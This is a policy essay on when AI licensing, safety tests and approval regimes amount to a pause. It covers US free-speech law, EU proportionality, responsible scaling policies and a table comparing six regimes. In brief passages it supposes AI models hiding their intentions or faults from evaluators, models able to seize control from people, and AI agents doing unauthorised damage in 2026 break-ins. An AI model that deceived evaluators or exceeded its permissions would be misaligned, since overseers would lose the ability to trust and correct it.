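First Amendment protection probably differs between the parts of an AI system. It probably covers training algorithms, because people write them and discuss them with one another. It probably doesn't cover weights, which only instruct a machine. It probably covers a chatbot's output when a person uses that output to say something. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, to treat its chatbot's output as speech.

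If the First Amendment does apply, Mark and Scher would defend a licence as an administrative restraint. Courts allow such restraints when the law sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, gives access to a court, and makes the government justify a refusal.

The last requirement is a problem for approval regulation, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the government had to justify every refusal, it might have to let models with inconclusive evidence proceed, and the approval scheme would work like a blocking power. *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sexually oriented businesses, offers a possible answer. Three justices would have relieved the city of this burden, reasoning that an applicant whose whole business depends on a licence is likely to challenge a refusal itself. That description fits AI developers well, but the reasoning did not win a majority.

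A licensing law could also avoid the burden if judges considered it neutral about content, like a park permit rule that limits the size of gatherings regardless of what people say there. A neutral law would still need adequate standards and effective court review, which the Supreme Court required in its 2002 decision on Chicago's park permits. Mark and Scher therefore go slightly too far when they write that such a law needs no procedural safeguards. The government would also have to show that the law served an important interest, and preventing mass casualties surely is one.

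Safety tests are harder to call content-neutral when they examine what a model writes. A rule against giving instructions for biological weapons singles out a subject, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training and advice to designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. The case is decent support for a narrow ban on help with weapons, but it would be much weaker support for a test like China's, which also covers political content.

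### Research and moratoria

Courts apply a stricter standard to restrictions on publishing research. Mark and Scher consider a scheme like the one for nuclear weapons, under which some information is secret from the moment somebody discovers it. To stop publication, the government would have to prove that publishing the information would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

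In 1979 the US government persuaded a trial judge to block a magazine article that claimed to explain the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The judge had clear evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, whereas an AI regulator would have to show that a particular paper on training methods would quickly lead to disaster. The 2026 break-ins prove that AI agents can do unauthorised damage, but they are not evidence that publishing a paper led to it.

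Mark and Scher's distinction is therefore convincing for published research, but less so for a moratorium, which they say would "riskily stray" towards the strictest category if the First Amendment protects AI development. Whether it would depends on what the moratorium prohibits. A ban on publishing algorithms restricts communication directly, while a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations restricts the use of machines, regardless of the resulting model's outputs. A court might find the training ban more neutral than a licence that depends on those outputs. The developer could reply that it cannot speak through a model without training it, and no court has settled the point.

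### Proportionality in EU law

European judges would examine a stop mainly for proportionality. A measure must be suitable for its aim, be no more burdensome than necessary, and not cause harm out of proportion to its benefit. A developer challenging a recall under the AI Act could argue that extra safeguards would have worked as well, much as the drilling companies argued that Salazar could have suspended individual rigs.

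EU courts give the authorities more discretion when the science is uncertain. The EU withdrew permission for an antibiotic in animal feed because it might help bacteria become resistant to human medicines, and in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) a court upheld the withdrawal. The EU could act before the risk was fully proven, but it needed a scientific assessment showing that the risk was more than hypothetical. By that standard, the Commission could probably defend withdrawing a model on incomplete evidence of danger, provided it had first evaluated the model and had reason to think a milder measure would not be enough.

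## Where the line between a pause and strong regulation falls

Courts have mostly not had to decide which stops are moratoria. The distinction matters more to voters and legislators, because some people who would support a safety test would oppose a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) thought that wide agreement was much more likely on pausing under certain conditions than on pausing immediately. He worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, and had spent months encouraging AI companies to adopt such conditions. But some people who agree on a conditional pause may expect developers to meet the conditions soon, while others expect that they never will.

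### The case for calling it a pause

Some people who want a pause say that a conditional rule is the best way to get one. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) defends responsible scaling policies, in which a company states what would make it stop building more capable models and what would let it start again. Evan Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has some idea of when it should end, and could write that condition into the policy.

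Hubinger wanted governments to make these policies compulsory and expected the conditions to tighten. Early models would mainly undergo capability evaluations, which show whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. He thought testers could already run these reliably. For a model that might be able to seize control from people, the developer would also have to understand its inner workings well enough to show that it would not try.

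Nobody knew how to do that in 2023, and METR had trouble in 2026 telling a safe model from one that hides its faults, which suggests that the problem remains. Developers would have to stop at that point until somebody solved it. Hubinger hoped they would then move money and staff from building bigger models to understanding them. He added that a full stop would probably also come about through thresholds that are "essentially impossible to meet".

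Opponents of strict rules fear the same outcome. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. A government could impose such restrictions openly or keep extending a temporary stop. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant. Governments could also tighten ordinary rules until they amounted to a ban. Barnett's example is nuclear power in the United States, where companies may still build plants but capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

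He gave two reasons why a temporary AI stop might last. First, people worry that a model could hide its intentions, and he doubted that developers could prove it wasn't doing so, even in decades. Second, the longer a stop lasted, the bigger the jump in progress governments would expect afterwards, and the less willing they would be to end it.

Barnett's argument is strong against a law that demands proof of safety, but weaker against one that sets a tolerable level of risk and specifies what evidence would be enough. The historical evidence he cites is also mixed, as he acknowledges. He counts the 2014 virus research pause among the moratoria that governments lifted quickly, although it lasted more than three years and a broader suspension followed in 2025.

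*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the think tank AEI, argues that a government can hardly certify a model as safe if the model's own developers cannot predict or eliminate its failures, and that a certificate would give people false security. But an official with the same doubts could refuse every certificate, so the scheme could approve every model or none, depending on who ran it.

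### The case for calling it ordinary regulation

Many people who fear a catastrophe want governments to be able to stop AI without stopping it now. They compare this power to a car's brakes, which have to be in place before an emergency. A government that licensed large training runs would learn who was training what, and it would have to hire people who could judge the evidence. It could then tell when a wider stop was necessary and enforce it. If it declared a six-month pause without these preparations, companies might postpone planned runs and spend the time buying chips and improving their algorithms.

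Supporters of compulsory safety standards place them between disclosure laws and a ban. A disclosure law like California's lets a developer publish an alarming report and release the model anyway, while a ban applies even if the evidence of safety is excellent. A standard gives developers a financial reason to produce that evidence, whereas a pause only gives them time. Aviation and drug regulators set standards before the science was mature, and companies improved the science to meet them. Supporters concede that the strictest version of such a standard would be nearly the same as a pause.

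The definition of approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* also assumes that passing is possible. They describe it as a minimum of required experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on them. If nobody could run an experiment good enough to earn a licence, the scheme would meet that definition only formally.

Some participants in the 2023 debate suggested another distinction, that a pause requires somebody to show that AI in general can be safe, while licensing requires a developer to show that its own model is. Others replied that a developer could also present evidence of safety under any workable pause. Manheim's proposal in *What's in a Pause?* supports this reply. He called it a moratorium but would have allowed systems that "reasonably demonstrate that they are low risk", though he admitted that it was unclear how they would do so.

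Some recent proposals treat a pause and strong regulation as separate measures. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the agreement that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in September 2026. It would require safety tests before release and limit how fast developers could use AI to automate AI development. It would also allow the United States and China to pause AI development altogether if the risks became too high. Amodei probably would not need the pause provision if he expected the tests to stop every developer.

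### The case that it is too weak

PauseAI includes model evaluations in its plan but warns that relying fully on them "is not enough". Several commenters on *RSPs are pauses done right* raised similar doubts. One pointed out that a sufficiently capable model could do harm before its evaluation was finished. A moratorium on every training run that might produce such a model would not depend on detecting the danger in time.

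Another reader expected developers to suppress whichever abilities the tests measured. Hubinger had assumed that dangerous abilities mostly rise together, so measuring a few would reveal the rest. But if a developer trains a model to fail a test on designing viruses, the result may no longer be a good indicator of its skill at hacking.

Companies also have a reason not to notice that they have reached a limit. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic gave this as one justification for changing its policy in February 2026. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced the company to take very expensive precautions or even pause. A law that relied on developers to report when their own models crossed a threshold would have the same weakness.

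Karnofsky feared that campaigners would ask for a full pause and get only part of one. If the decision had been his in 2023, he would have stopped general improvements in AI worldwide, along with work on the chips and algorithms behind them. But he thought a real law might stop only large training runs, and that "extraordinarily fast progress" might follow when the law ended or somebody found a way round it.

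Suppose every year companies can afford twice as much computing for a training run and need half as much to reach a given ability (both invented figures). Their largest runs become four times as effective each year. If a law freezes the size of runs for three years while chips and algorithms keep improving, the first run afterwards can be 64 times as effective as one from just before the freeze. Without the law, developers would probably have reached that level through several intermediate models, and testers could have examined each one. The jump would be smaller if the freeze discouraged companies from investing in chips.

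Karnofsky was open to some partial pauses. He thought an American law capping training runs at the largest size reached at the time would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. These tentative views suggest that how long a stop is likely to last can matter as much as how much it covers.

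### Whose views have changed since 2023

The policy that Anthropic (2026) announced in February drops the company's earlier pledge to pause. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the work on it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. Some of its readers dispute that his position has been consistent, and one recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

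There is evidence for both accounts. METR's original 2023 description of these policies allowed for a clause letting a company continue if its rivals did, and Karnofsky wrote that year that regulation would be necessary. But he accepts that people could easily have understood Anthropic to be promising to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this. The clearest change is that he now has less confidence in fixed commitments, because they may bind a company to precautions that turn out to be a poor use of its effort.

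Amodei has moved towards accepting a pause. In October 2023 he said that stopping indefinitely, or for a specified period, didn't make much sense to him, according to a reader's comment on Hubinger's essay. His 2026 plan would let two governments stop all AI development, but the stop would depend on the level of risk, so the plan doesn't fully reverse his earlier view.

OpenAI seems to have moved the other way. It openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. By June 2026, when the government was approving each customer for GPT-5.6, OpenAI objected to making that control permanent.

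A reader who reviewed Hubinger's essay in early 2025 thought its slogan was wrong about voluntary policies but could be roughly right about policies that governments enforced, preferably internationally. Hubinger's plan did include government enforcement, though his title didn't mention it.

### Five questions

All three positions can be right about different rules. To find out which one fits a particular rule, a legislator can ignore its title and ask:

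- Does it forbid untested work?
- Can any developer pass today?
- Does the stop reach all developers at the frontier?
- Does it reach training and internal use?
- Can the applicant end it by its own efforts?

A rule is a pause in substance if it makes all frontier developers stop the work until a condition is met, nobody can meet that condition today, and no developer can end the stop alone. What the rule pauses depends on whether it covers training and internal use. A rule that blocks every release but leaves the rest of a company's work alone pauses releases while development continues.

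How a rule treats untested work matters because evidence can stay inconclusive for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards on a model because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk of misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". Approval regulation could have stopped the model throughout those months, while a blocking power would have left it on sale.

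A government could find out whether anyone can pass a proposed test by running it on existing models before the law takes effect. If one model passed, other companies would at least know that passing was possible, although the successful company might have a monopoly until they caught up.

How much AI development a stop halts depends on which countries it covers as well as on how the law is worded. An American pause would leave Chinese developers free to continue. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argued that too many people involved in AI don't want to slow down for a stop to rely on their goodwill. A stop may also cover less frontier development over time. Barnett estimated that even if an international ban raised the cost of producing computer hardware by 1,000%, ordinary progress could cancel the increase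 within about a decade.

The cases of Boeing and California's utilities differ in whether the applicant had the power to end the stop. Boeing could repair its aircraft, but the utilities could not approve a method of waste disposal. Lobbying the government doesn't count as having that power, because anyone subject to a law can lobby.

### Six regimes compared

| Regime | Forbids untested work? | Can anyone pass today? | Reaches the whole frontier? | Reaches training and internal use? | Can the applicant end it? | Result |
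|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | No | No pass needed | No, it targets particular models | Disputed | Usually, by adding safeguards | Strong regulation |
| China's test before launch | Yes, for public services | Yes | Only public services in mainland China | No | Yes | Strong regulation |
| June 2026 order against Anthropic | No, it required a licence for two models | No test existed | No | Only use by foreign staff | Partly | Suspension of one company's products |
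| FRONTIER Act | No | No pass needed | No, each order needs its own finding | Yes, both | Yes, if a repair exists | Strong regulation |
| Sanders and Casar pause | Yes, above its threshold | No | Yes, within the United States | Training, with internal use unclear | No | Pause |
| California's nuclear condition | Yes, for new fission plants | No | Yes, within the state | It stops construction, the nearest equivalent | No | Pause |

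None of the AI measures already in use is a pause. The order against Anthropic came closest, because one official wanted it to last until the government was ready, but Anthropic's competitors kept their models on sale. If the Commerce Department had sent the same order to every frontier developer, and none could check its users' nationality, all their latest models would have gone offline. That would have been a de facto moratorium on public access, though developers could have kept training.

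Officials can also change how a rule works without changing its text. The James Madison Institute says that China's registry began as a light requirement that services met after launch. It became a licensing scheme when regulators started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and political content. The scheme is still far from a pause, but if regulators stopped granting approvals, it would become one for public services without any new law.

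The same could happen under the FRONTIER Act if the commerce secretary served an order on every frontier developer and kept renewing the orders, but this is unlikely because the secretary would have to justify each one separately. The Sanders and Casar pause would change the other way, from a pause to regulation, once its new agency began reviewing models. A regime's place in the table is therefore accurate only while officials keep applying the regime in the same way.

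### A fair test that every frontier model fails

The hardest regime to classify is one in which the test is fair but no model passes it. Suppose a regulator checks whether outsiders can get a model to help them make a biological weapon. It publishes its method a year in advance and treats every company alike. It tests ten new models, and all ten fail. The developers complain that the government has imposed a pause, and the regulator replies that it has only applied the rules.

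The developers are right about the effect. Blocking all ten models is a de facto moratorium, however fair the test was. Fairness matters to whether the stop is justified, and the regulator may have an excellent case for stopping them. The stop may also be narrower than the developers suggest. If last year's weaker models pass, the regulator has in effect capped capability at last year's level, much as the 2023 letter would have capped it at GPT-4's.

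How long the moratorium lasts depends on why the models failed. If the fix is known and just costs money, as with better protection against theft, the moratorium is the first phase of strong regulation. Other failures may need a scientific discovery that nobody knows how to make.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's old policy led to both kinds of problem. One level required safeguards that were hard for users to bypass. This was difficult but achievable, and he believes the requirement got departments across the company to cooperate and produced much stronger safeguards than Anthropic would otherwise have had. People generally understood the next level to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought they might have to meet that requirement within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do so without pausing development, possibly for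 years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar.

By his account, the harder requirement did not focus people's efforts. They lost their earlier urgency and had to choose between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. This counts against Hubinger's hope that a block would push developers into solving the problem. But it is weak evidence about how companies would respond to a law, because Anthropic could rewrite its own policy and eventually did. A company that could not rewrite the requirement might have tried harder.

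The number of developers working on a problem can make a large difference, as long as they are trying different solutions. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance every month of finding a way to pass. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds within six months is:

1 − 0.9^(5 × 6) ≈ 96%

If five developers each have a 1% chance of succeeding each month, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds within six months falls to 26%. If they all depend on the same discovery, five attempts may be hardly better than one, and a single developer with the same monthly chance has about a 6% chance in six months. A regulator could reasonably expect a brief stop in the first situation, but should expect a long pause in the last.

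Developers also need permission to experiment while they are stopped, or they can only wait for somebody else to discover how to pass. A fair test that everybody fails is therefore best classed as strong regulation while there is a known way to pass and developers are free to pursue it. If there is no known way to pass, the test is in substance a pause until somebody finds one.

### Whether intention and labels matter

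A critic could object that these questions leave out the lawmakers' purpose. A legislature that sets a test in good faith and is disappointed when everyone fails has acted differently from one that chose the test so that everyone would fail. Courts sometimes consider purpose too, as the Supreme Court did with California's nuclear condition.

A regulator's intentions are most useful for predicting what it will do next. A regulator that wants a ban may raise the standard as soon as a developer meets it, so its motives affect whether anyone will be able to pass next year. But a condition that no company can meet blocks the same training runs today, whatever the legislature intended.

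Labels are a poorer guide, because people choose them to win arguments. A White House order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but R Street Institute described the order against Anthropic ten days later as "the mandatory preclearance regime" that the first order had disclaimed. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, called the order against Anthropic a de facto ban on the company's most powerful model. That fairly describes what happened to one model, but it could mislead readers into thinking that frontier AI development had stopped.

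The label "voluntary" can be just as misleading. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The Center for Data Innovation opposes licensing, but its *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) also warns that an informal approach would leave developers unsure how much influence the government had over their releases. Until the framework is public, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may decline a review or what would happen to a model that did badly in one.

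The Cato Institute opposes drug-style approval for AI, but it considers the White House's improvised method worse in some respects. A drug regulator has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and companies can predict the result to some extent. So even a firm opponent of licensing can care less about what a regime is called than about whether applicants know what they have to prove.

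Labels matter when people are deciding what to support. Someone who votes for safety tests, believing that careful companies will pass, has reason to feel cheated if the law's drafters expected every company to fail. Hubinger said plainly that impossible thresholds would amount to a full stop. A politician who proposes such thresholds should be equally plain, because the wide agreement Karnofsky hoped for would not last long if half the people who joined it discovered they had voted for a pause by mistake.
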